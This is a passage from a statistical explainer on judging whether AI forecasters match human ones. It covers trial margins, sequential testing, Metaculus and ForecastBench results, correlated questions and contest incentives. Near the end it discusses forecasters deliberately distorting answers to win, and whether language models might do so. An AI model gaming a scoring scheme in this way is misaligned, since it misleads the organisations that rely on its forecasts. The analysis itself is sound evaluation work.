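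The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The trial did not show that it was superior (p = 0.41) or equivalent, since the rate with AI could be as much as a third lower. The evidence for equality is stronger for specificity, since 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups got a negative result, with intervals from 98.4% to 98.6%. AI-supported screening also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%.

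The 20% margin allowed for about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. Women who attend screening and managers who are short of radiologists might disagree about whether that is acceptable. Even with that margin, the trial was small for its purpose, because interval cancers are rare. The rates imply about 82 cases with AI and 93 without. A rough calculation from those numbers suggests that if the true rates had been equal, the trial would have had only about a 22% chance of passing. It passed because the observed rate was 12% lower with AI. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result supports handing over the second reading of most examinations to the AI, but provides no evidence about letting it read alone.

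### Checking a growing record

MASAI's protocol defined the analysis of interval cancers in advance, but a forecasting record grows one question at a time, and people naturally look at it along the way. Each look is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If the organisation tests after every 20 questions and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, its risk of a false positive over 100 questions rises from 5% to 14%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for equally spaced looks and the stricter threshold that brings the overall risk back to 5%.

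| Number of looks | Risk of a false positive at p < 0.05 | Threshold that keeps the risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

With 1,000 looks the risk is 53%, and someone who never stops testing is certain to find a difference that doesn't exist eventually. Pocock's example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma with five planned looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single planned test, but it missed the threshold of 0.0158 for five looks, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

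Statisticians already knew about the problem. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining it to doctors in two pages and two simple tables. Practice was slow to change. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had looked at results while the trial was still running, and most had no rule for when to stop.

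Pocock's correction requires the organisation to fix the number of looks in advance. This is realistic for a committee that meets every quarter, but less so for a public leaderboard that updates daily or a vendor who can wait for a week of good results before approaching customers.

### Confidence sequences and e-processes

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, offer a method that stays valid however often people check the results and whenever they stop. It works like a series of bets. Suppose a sceptic says that the AI is, on average, no better than the analysts. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the sceptic on each question, winning when the AI gets the better score and losing when the analysts do. The bets are set so that if the sceptic is right, the gambler can't expect to have more than $1 at any stopping point. Statisticians call the gambler's running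 wealth an e-process, and its value at any given moment an e-value.

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved an inequality which implies that, in a game with such terms, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. So the organisation can check the gambler's wealth after every question and reject the sceptic's claim as soon as that wealth reaches $20, with a total risk of wrongly rejecting the claim of at most 5%.

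In Choe and Ramdas's version, the wealth after t questions is

exp(λ × sum of the paired differences − ψ × V).

Here λ is the size of the stake. V measures how much the paired differences have varied, by adding up the squared gap between each one and the average of those before it. Without the deduction, the exponential would grow from noise alone. The deduction's rate, ψ, depends on the stake and the largest possible difference.

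In the earlier case, the AI gives 70% and the analysts 60%, so the AI gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. With a stake of λ = 1, the gambler's wealth rises by about 7% or falls by about 13%. If the true probability is 65%, the two forecasts are equally good and the wealth shrinks very slightly on average. If it is 70%, the wealth grows, and half the time it reaches $20 within about 500 questions. The best stake depends on the AI's edge, which nobody knows beforehand, so Choe and Ramdas spread the initial dollar over many different stakes.

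To build a confidence sequence, the gambler makes the same kind of bet against every possible value of the edge, not only zero. After each question, the values the gambler has not yet beaten form a range. Because the range has two ends, the gambler bets in both directions and the threshold rises to $40. With 95% probability, every range from the first question to the last contains the AI's true average edge up to that point. An ordinary 95% interval gives that guarantee only for a single look. The organisation can use the same sequence for all three claims, concluding that the AI is better once the range lies above zero, non-inferior once it lies above −m, and equivalent once it fits between −m and +m.

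Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the win probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The two were often close, as in the first game of the 2019 World Series, when FiveThirtyEight gave the Washington Nationals a 37.9% chance and the odds implied 34.9%. After all the games, the odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 (95% range). A gambler betting against the claim that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good would have turned $1 into $2,979.

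The range moved clearly to one side of zero only after about 10,000 games, or four seasons. The lead is tiny compared with the edges in the earlier sample-size tables, but baseball is hard to predict. The betting odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.009, and their lead over FiveThirtyEight is nearly a fifth of that.

What such a result shows depends on which hypothesis the gambler bet against. Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better on average. An earlier method by Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel tests whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step, and rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the other was better at some point. The Henzi-Ziegel test could therefore favor an AI that beat the analysts slightly on Sundays and lost badly the rest of the week. In a comparison of rain forecasts for Frankfurt, there was strong evidence that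 one method was better than its rival at some time between 2012 and 2017, but not that it was better on average.

The baseball comparison suits the method because games resolve quickly. An organisation's questions may all stay open until June, with new ones added in the meantime. Choe and Ramdas provide weaker versions of the method for forecasts made several rounds ahead, but describe a confidence sequence for this case as an unsolved problem. The main method also requires scores with a fixed range, so it works for the Brier score but needs adapting for the log score. Because it assumes nothing about how forecasters or the world behave over time, its conclusions concern only the past. To conclude that the AI will stay ahead, the organisation has to assume that the future will be similar enough to the past.

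### What the protection costs

Choe and Ramdas simulated two equally good forecasters and compared them repeatedly with the Diebold-Mariano test. After about 100 rounds, more than 5% of runs had produced a false positive, and the share kept rising. The test's assumptions held throughout, so repeated testing alone caused the excess false positives.

Choe and Ramdas argue that avoiding this need not take more data. In another simulation, one forecaster pulled ahead abruptly after some 7,000 rounds, and their method detected it nearly as quickly as the Diebold-Mariano test. This case was favourable because the gap was large enough for any method to find soon. More data is needed when the advantage is small and steady. In the example with forecasts of 70% and 60%, the gambler needs roughly 900 questions to have an 80% chance of reaching $20, while a single test needs about 520. For the full confidence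 sequence, one of the paper's formulas implies a range about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, even at the sample size where it performs best. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many questions.

Pocock's correction needs fewer questions than the confidence sequence. With five planned looks, it needs at most about a quarter more questions than a single test, and often fewer, because a large edge will show up early. An organisation that can keep to a schedule should use it. If everyone will be able to see the scores on a screen, the organisation should plan for the extra questions the confidence sequence needs, because someone will propose a handover in whichever week the AI looks best.

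## What contests between AI and human forecasters have shown

Since July 2024, Metaculus has set AI forecasters against its Pros in a series of tournaments, first called AI Benchmarking and now FutureEval. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Humans led both contests in 2024 and 2025. By mid-2026 the gaps were too small for either contest to measure, and some writers concluded that AI had caught up.

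### How Metaculus runs its contest

Each season, Metaculus has AI systems, which it calls bots, answer several hundred questions, and ten Pros answer about 100 of the same ones. In spring 2026, it drew the Pros' questions at random, with some scheduling constraints, from those it was about to give the bots. They included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed.

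Metaculus ranks the bots on questions the Pros don't answer, and the top ten become the bot team. Choosing the bots that did best against the Pros would partly mean choosing the luckiest ones. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on 198 scored questions. On a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its ten members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score is a paired difference in log scores, multiplied by 100. For a yes/no question that resolves yes, it is

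100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 50%, the bots gain 18 points if it happens and lose 22 if it doesn't. An average of zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did, such as 41% instead of 50%.

### Six seasons of results

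| Season | Bot team | Bots' average score | 95% interval | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 bots | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 bot | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 bots | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 bots | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 bots | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 bots | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 0.935 |

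The first four rows come from *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses. The last row comes from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which Metaculus published on December 1. The summer interval is calculated from the average and the p-value.

Metaculus changed the contest over time. The first team had nine bots because a team of nine scored best on the bot-only questions, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*. In the next season, Metaculus used a team of one. In the first quarter of 2025, it began using a fixed team of ten and, according to Wilson and Bash, added numeric and multiple-choice questions to what had been a yes/no contest.

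The Pros won three of the first four seasons by the usual standard of statistical significance. In the other, the fourth quarter of 2024, the result depends on the choice of test. Metaculus reported a two-sided p-value of 0.079, but a one-sided test of whether the Pros were better would give about 0.04, which is significant. Metaculus used one-sided tests for the second quarter of 2025 and for spring 2026 (where it reported 0.247), then a two-sided one for summer. The choice changes the verdict only in the fourth quarter of 2024, but that is a good reason to settle the test in advance.

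The bots' score got worse in the first half of 2025, even though their underlying models were improving. Metaculus suggests that the new question types were hard for the bots, which averaged −32.9 on multiple-choice questions in the second quarter, and that the Pros had had time to practise working as a team. The apparent decline may also have been noise, since Metaculus could not rule out the same true gap of about 15 points in all four seasons.

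The improvement after that is much harder to attribute to chance. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots' average rose by nearly 19 points, about four times the standard error of the change. It rose one more point by summer, a change well within the range expected from chance (p = 0.784).

### How much noise the intervals contain

Anyone can calculate the noise in these contests from the published intervals. The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.98 standard errors each way, so the standard error was 1.82 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

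By the earlier sample-size formula, with a standard deviation of 18 points, a one-sided test would need about 1,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true Pro advantage of 1.25 points. Metaculus now runs three seasons a year with about 100 shared questions in each, so collecting that many would take more than four years. With Spring's 99 questions, the test had only about a one in six chance of detecting an advantage of that size.

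The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a standard deviation of 42 points. Two teams typically differ by 18 points when one gives 60% to what happens and the other gives 50%, and by 42 points when the forecasts are more like 76% and 50%. So the two teams probably disagreed much less in spring 2026 than a year earlier. This is further evidence that the bots had improved, although a different mix of questions could explain some of the change.

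A season without a big upset can also make the scores look less noisy than they are. Suppose that in spring the bots had given a 2% chance, and the Pros 10%, to an event that happened. The bots would have lost 161 points on that question. If the teams' actual scores on it were equal, this loss would have lowered the bots' average from −1.25 to about −2.9 and raised the standard deviation from 18 to 24. The spring interval reflects only the surprises that occurred among those 99 questions.

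The spring result was also close partly because the bots averaged +3.47 on the numeric questions. They averaged −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus' software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the bots aren't penalised for their worst numeric answers. People can't enter such forecasts either, but they may be less likely to try. Metaculus warns that the samples for each type are small, but an organisation that asks mainly yes/no questions should still look at the yes/no score first.

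### Whether the bots are no worse

Metaculus tests whether one team is better and has not set a non-inferiority margin. The table below uses a 5-point margin only as an illustration, with 90% intervals as before.

| Season | Standard error | 90% interval | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 5.3 | −20.1 to −2.5 | Pros better |
| Q4 2024 | 5.0 | −17.2 to −0.6 | Pros better, by a one-sided test |
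| Q1 2025 | 5.4 | −26.6 to −8.8 | Pros better by more than 5 points |
| Q2 2025 | 4.3 | −27.2 to −12.8 | Pros better by more than 5 points |
| Spring 2026 | 1.8 | −4.3 to 1.8 | Bots no worse, given the margin |
| Summer 2026 | 3.2 | −5.5 to 5.0 | Undecided |

The bots pass in spring but narrowly fail in summer, even though their summer average was closer to zero, because the summer result was noisier. The summer average of −0.26 had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2. The p-value for the change since spring implies nearly the same figure. If Metaculus again used about 100 questions, the standard deviation was about 32 points, compared with 18 in spring. With that much noise, bots exactly as good as the humans would have had slightly less than an even chance of passing.

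An organisation could also average the two 2026 seasons. That gives about −0.8, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 2.3, which passes. But nobody planned to combine the seasons before seeing the results, and the bots in the team may have differed between seasons.

Five points is also a generous margin, and it could allow a considerably worse forecaster to pass. If the Pros correctly give an event a 50% chance, a forecaster who says 65% or 35% scores about 5 points worse than they do on average. That is a Brier score difference of about 0.024, nearly as large as the lead that superforecasters had over the general public on ForecastBench. With a margin of 2.5 points, neither 2026 season passes. Two equal teams would then need about 330 questions for an 80% chance of passing at the spring noise level, or about 1,000 at the summer level.

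### Teams, individuals and single bots

When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions in the second quarter of 2025, the ten Pros took the first ten places. In spring 2026 they took nine of the top ten, and two bots finished ahead of the lowest-ranked Pro. Wilson reports that by summer the Pros held the top four places but only six of the top ten.

These rankings make the Pros look further ahead than the team scores do. One possible reason is that taking a median helps the bots more than the Pros. Ten bots built by different people may make different mistakes, which partly cancel, whereas the Pros have already seen each other's forecasts. Metaculus also ranks individuals by their total scores, so a bot that misses questions falls behind. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average of the leading entrants in spring but came fifteenth because it answered only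 71 of the 99 questions. Answering fewer questions also made its average less certain.

Most organisations would use a single system, and the team result doesn't cover that case. In spring, the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team when Metaculus tested it alone. Even if its result was no noisier than the team's, its 90% interval would reach down to about −7.5, so it would fail the test with the 5-point margin. Adding more bots to a team can also lower its score, because weaker bots make the median forecast worse. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

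The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, although the averages were almost level. If each side were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But counting wins is a bad way to measure accuracy because it ignores the margins. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 20%. The second forecaster is wrong but gets the better score seven times in ten, and loses by a larger margin the other three times. Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins in spring were by larger margins than the Pros' wins, so the average score is the fairer comparison.

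### ForecastBench and the parity announcement

ForecastBench contains only yes/no questions. About half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets such as Polymarket. Karger and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024 using only questions about events whose outcomes were still unknown, and expert forecasters beat the best language model.

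In October 2025 the best model still trailed superforecasters by 0.02 on the Brier score, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute projected at the time that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute announced that models had likely done so, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

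The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast and reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is close to significant, so the institute called the systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

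The superforecasters nevertheless stayed at the top of the table the institute posted with the announcement. If the p-values measure how far each system trailed them, as that ranking suggests, Cassi was behind by about a quarter of a standard error and the other three by roughly one. A test at the usual 5% level could then rule out a shortfall of more than about 1.9 standard errors for Cassi and 2.7 for Google DeepMind's system. With an invented standard error of 0.005 on the Brier score, those limits would be about 0.009 and 0.014. An organisation willing to tolerate a shortfall of up to 0.01 could then accept Cassi's system as no worse than the superforecasters but not Google DeepMind's, although the institute described both in the same words. The announcement sets no such margin, so it doesn't settle the overall comparison by itself.

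The evidence that AI is better is strongest for dataset questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. A system can appear there once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days, compared with 50 days for the main leaderboard. The institute says its checks suggest that these early rankings hold up, and that many of the systems "likely" outperform superforecasters. It also says language models may have an advantage on these questions because the work is mostly looking up data and calculating base rates.

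Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time the institute had seen a system do so. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the distinction. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its examples are fair. Questions about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July would be the warmest on record, depend heavily on data that anyone can look up. Entrants also see the market price, and *The Copier Line* reports that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench has demonstrably beaten it.

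The institute listed several caveats. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the new systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, and the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The results could change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals also overlap substantially, which the institute considers more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

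It promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison again. No results from that round appear to have come out by early December. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. ForecastBench's evidence for "beat" covers only some kinds of question and consists mostly of rankings.

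### Earlier claims from backtests

Companies and researchers had claimed before that AI matched human forecasters, mostly on the basis of backtests. *AI Forecasting in 2026* criticises a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system beat the crowd only because its developers recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's. Without recalibration, it scored 0.0999.

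Even without that problem, the lead was only 0.0018. If the system's forecasts were typically 0.05 from the crowd's and the events were at even odds, detecting a lead that small would take nearly 4,800 questions. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster led superforecasters by 0.003 in two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. Its developers also tested it on 64 live market questions, but compared it with market prices instead of superforecasters and acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate.

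### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots, has produced some of the most quoted evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted that humans had finished first and second in the latest Cup and a bot from the company Preseen third. He concluded that people and AI were realistically in a "statistical dead heat". By August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks AI is now close to top human performance, but he compares these placings to exhibition results and doesn't think they prove equality. His caution runs against his own interest, because he works with Preseen.

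A Cup has only about fifty questions, and with that few, the perfect forecaster in Bosse's simulation often lost to a noisy one. Third place is good evidence that Preseen's bot is much better than a typical entrant, but it is not enough to tell whether the bot is better or worse than the people who finished just above and below it.

A large number of entrants can also make a rank look better than it is. One of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd in a field of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, but most entrants answered only some of the questions, which limited how many points they could collect. Among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, in the lower half.

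## Correlated questions and lucky winners

The sample sizes calculated so far count each resolved question as a separate piece of evidence, but the outcomes of real questions often share causes. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* gives the example of 15 questions about which countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox before 2025. Most would resolve yes if the virus spread and no if it stayed contained. A single interest rate decision can likewise settle questions about mortgage costs, the currency and bank shares.

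*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) examines 32 Polymarket markets case by case. Twelve concern a single US confrontation with Venezuela and six concern another with Iran, so the 32 markets may depend on as few as 16 separate events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call independence "a reasonable assumption for markets drawn from heterogeneous topics", but their benchmark picks markets with high trading volume and rising interest, and many of those would be about the same event in the week of an invasion.

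### When shared causes matter

Correlated outcomes make a comparison noisier only if they push the paired differences in the same direction. From the earlier formula for a paired difference in Brier scores, the covariance between two questions' differences is

4(b₁ − p₁)(b₂ − p₂) × covariance of the two outcomes,

where b is the analysts' forecast and p the AI's. Suppose the analysts give each of the 15 countries a 20% chance of mpox and the AI gives each 30%. If the virus reaches them all, the AI gains 0.15 on every question, and if it reaches none, the AI loses 0.05 on every question. The 15 questions then amount to little more than one. But if the AI is higher than the analysts on eight countries and lower on seven, most of the gains and losses cancel, however far the virus spreads.

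Paired differences can also be correlated when the outcomes are not. An AI might read central bank statements better than the analysts but know less than they do about local wars. The differences would then tend to be positive on rate questions and negative on war questions, and the average difference would depend on how many of each the test included.

### The effective sample size

Suppose n questions fall into clusters of m, with one cluster for each underlying event. Each paired difference has variance σ². Two differences in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and differences in separate clusters are uncorrelated. A cluster's total then has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

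variance of a cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up the n/m clusters and dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent questions it would be σ²/n, so the correlated questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the inflation of the variance the design effect in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts written by the same person, and defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

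If 500 questions form 50 clusters of 10 and the correlation within clusters, ρ, is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 500 questions then provide about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the standard error is nearly twice what the formula for independent questions gives. A perfect AI whose forecasts differed from the analysts' by 0.15 would need about 1,020 questions instead of 275.

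| How 500 questions are spread (ρ = 0.3) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 500 events, 1 question each | 500 |
| 100 events, 5 each | 227 |
| 50 events, 10 each | 135 |
| 10 events, 50 each | 32 |

Adding questions about the same 50 events helps very little, because the effective size cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167. Uneven clusters reduce the effective size more than the average cluster size suggests. If 100 of the 500 questions depend on one election and the other 400 form clusters of 10, the effective size falls from 135 to about 55.

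### A shock shared by a whole period

Some causes affect nearly every question in a test. Suppose an AI consistently gives slightly lower probabilities than the analysts do to dramatic events such as coups, resignations and market crashes. If none happen in a given quarter, the AI will score better than the analysts on all of those questions, even those that seem unrelated.

In that case, the whole test is one cluster, so m equals n and the effective size is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 questions provide as much evidence as about 91 independent ones, and 10,000 provide as much as about 99.

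Small changes in how often events happen can produce a correlation of 0.01. If 20% of the dramatic events happen on average and the share varies by about four percentage points from quarter to quarter, the outcomes have a correlation of 0.01. If the AI's forecasts are always below the analysts' by the same amount, the paired differences have the same correlation. When the standard deviation of a paired difference is 0.15, the shared shock has a standard deviation of 0.015, which is larger than many of the edges an organisation would want to detect.

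The shock also can't be detected in data from one quarter. It raises or lowers all the differences together, so it doesn't increase the spread used to calculate the standard error. With 1,000 questions, the reported standard error would be less than a third of the true one.

Spreading the same questions over time helps a lot. If each quarter has its own independent shock, 1,000 questions spread over four quarters provide about as much evidence as 290 independent questions, and over ten quarters about as much as 500.

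### How large the correlations are

There appears to be no published estimate of ρ for paired differences between AI and human forecasts. Metaculus chooses weights by judgment instead. In a group of N related questions, it gives each one a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Metaculus counts three related questions as 1.5 in total, and would count the 15 mpox questions as 3.75. Those weights imply, by the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of 0.5 for a group of three and about 0.2 for a group of 15. In its first contest, about 40% of the questions had full weight and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so 100 questions counted as roughly 70. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people might choose different weights.

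Metaculus's later results allow a rough check for shocks that affect a whole season. The four bot-team averages it reported from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025 have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Noise within each season would produce about 5.0 by itself, so the averages show no sign of a seasonal shock. But four seasons can't rule one out. With ρ = 0.01, the expected standard deviation would be about 7 points, and four seasons would still produce 5.2 or less about a third of the time.

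Clustering on other AI tests ranges from slight to extreme. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.04 between software tasks from the same code repository. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, questions built from the same rule had correlations near 0.9. Its roughly 5,000 questions provided only as much evidence as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for this raised the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

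Those figures describe the scores of single systems. Paired differences may be less correlated, because subtracting one score from another removes shared difficulty. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of the software tasks, the typical correlation fell from 0.034 to 0.012. Clustering can still change conclusions about paired comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard based on 12,032 questions. The test was too small to separate four of the pairs reliably when Kotawala treated the questions as independent. After allowing for clustering within the test's 14 subject areas, it was too small to separate six.

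### Corrections and their limits

Clustered standard errors are the simplest correction. The analyst adds up the paired differences for each event, then calculates the standard error from the variation between those totals. The analyst doesn't have to estimate ρ but does have to decide which questions belong together, and the method doesn't correct for any correlations the analyst overlooks. It also needs many events.

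A bootstrap can resample whole clusters in the same way, and Qiu tested how well this works with few clusters. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time contained it 97% of the time with 50 maths templates, 85% with ten, and 53% with two software repositories. With one repository they never contained it, because a single cluster gives no information about how clusters differ.

Qiu estimated ρ from other data and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. That brought the interval's success rate back to between 93% and 98% for scores based on the average success of single attempts. An organisation could estimate ρ from earlier forecasting rounds. It would have to assume that the new AI disagrees with the analysts in a similar pattern, but ρ varied about tenfold between systems in Qiu's software data.

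A block bootstrap usually resamples stretches of time, such as whole months. This accounts for unidentified correlations between questions, as long as they don't last longer than a block. But a year has only 12 months, and if none of them included a financial crisis, resampling can't add one.

A shock that affects a whole period can be detected only by comparing results from separate periods. Paleka and colleagues point out that the forecasting dates have to change as well as the resolution dates. If an AI makes all its forecasts in September 2024, the outcomes of questions that resolve in spring 2025 and in autumn 2025 both depend on the still unknown result of that November's US election. Collecting results from separate periods takes time, during which the AI may change, and provides few data points. With four periods, the average has to be 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant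 at the two-sided 5% level, instead of about 2 with many periods.

An organisation can also limit the number of questions per event from the start. According to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, staff chose the Pros' questions by hand to cover varied themes and avoid correlated resolutions. Choosing questions this way takes little effort and makes each one more informative, but a shock that affects every theme can still correlate the resolutions. It may also make the test less like the organisation's real work if its decisions depend heavily on one election.

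Giving related questions less weight has a similar effect after the fact. One of Metaculus' own bots had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. Counting those three as 1.5 questions, and applying the other weights, moved it from 13th to 6th. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. Neither bot's forecasts had changed, which suggests that ranks meant little at that stage.

### Gambling on a shared cause

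Shared causes also reward forecasters who gamble. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A fair coin is flipped first, out of sight, and the result sets the chance of heads on every later flip at either two-thirds or one-third. Forecasters don't know which, so the honest forecast for each later flip is 50%. One gambler assumes the chance is two-thirds and always forecasts that, while another does the same with one-third.

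| Forecast for each flip | Average log score if heads are favoured | If tails are favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| One-half | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| One-third | −0.87 | −0.64 |

Higher scores are better. The honest forecaster has the best average score over both cases, −0.69 against about −0.75 for either gambler, but in each case one of the gamblers is expected to score higher. In a contest with 100 flips, the honest forecaster would finish first only about 4% of the time.

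More flips make this worse. With 400 flips, an ordinary paired test would find the lucky gambler significantly better than the honest forecaster more than 90% of the time. The test fails because the flips share a cause. Their correlation is 1/9, so however many there are, they provide no more evidence than nine independent flips.

For example, an AI that in September 2024 treated one candidate's victory as certain, and based all its forecasts for 2025 on it, would have had roughly an even chance of looking brilliant. Some people gamble like this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who "tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They think it unclear whether current language models do the same, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other. Even without any intent to gamble, if an organisation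 tests many systems with different biases, the top one is likely to be one whose bias matched what happened.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that contests reward gambling even when the questions are independent. They simulated a ten-question contest 10,000 times with four groups: ten skilled, honest forecasters; ten unskilled ones; ten skilled ones who slightly exaggerated every forecast; and five skilled ones who changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. The last group reached the top five most often, and the skilled, honest forecasters did so least often.

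In another of their simulations, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others on five numeric questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of them. The benefit of distorting a single answer shrank considerably after about ten questions. Sempere and Lawsen therefore recommend longer contests, or replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. An organisation that promises its contract to whichever AI finishes first creates the same incentive to distort forecasts.

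### Why the best forecaster may not win

Aldous shows that accurate forecasters can lose large contests even when nobody gambles. He simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

This happens because the best forecasters give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. Weaker forecasters' answers vary more, and with so many of them, some will happen to err in the direction of what occurred. Suppose all 100 events have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time, so their squared errors always add up to 25 (lower is better). Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. With 300 contestants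 whose errors range up to 30 percentage points, Aldous expects a winning score of around 23.

The result depends on how accurate the contestants are. When even the best had errors of 5 percentage points or more, greater accuracy did increase the chance of winning, though less than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently. In practice they read the same news and often err in the same direction, so their forecasts differ less. AI systems may be especially alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets of ten AI agents in which all ten were right, or all ten wrong, far more often than if their errors had been independent.

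### The best of many systems

A similar calculation applies when an organisation tests many AI systems and looks at the best one. Suppose the systems are all exactly as good as the analysts and their results are independent.

| Systems tested | Expected lead of the best one | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 40% |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors | 99% |
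| 500 | 3.0 standard errors | almost 100% |

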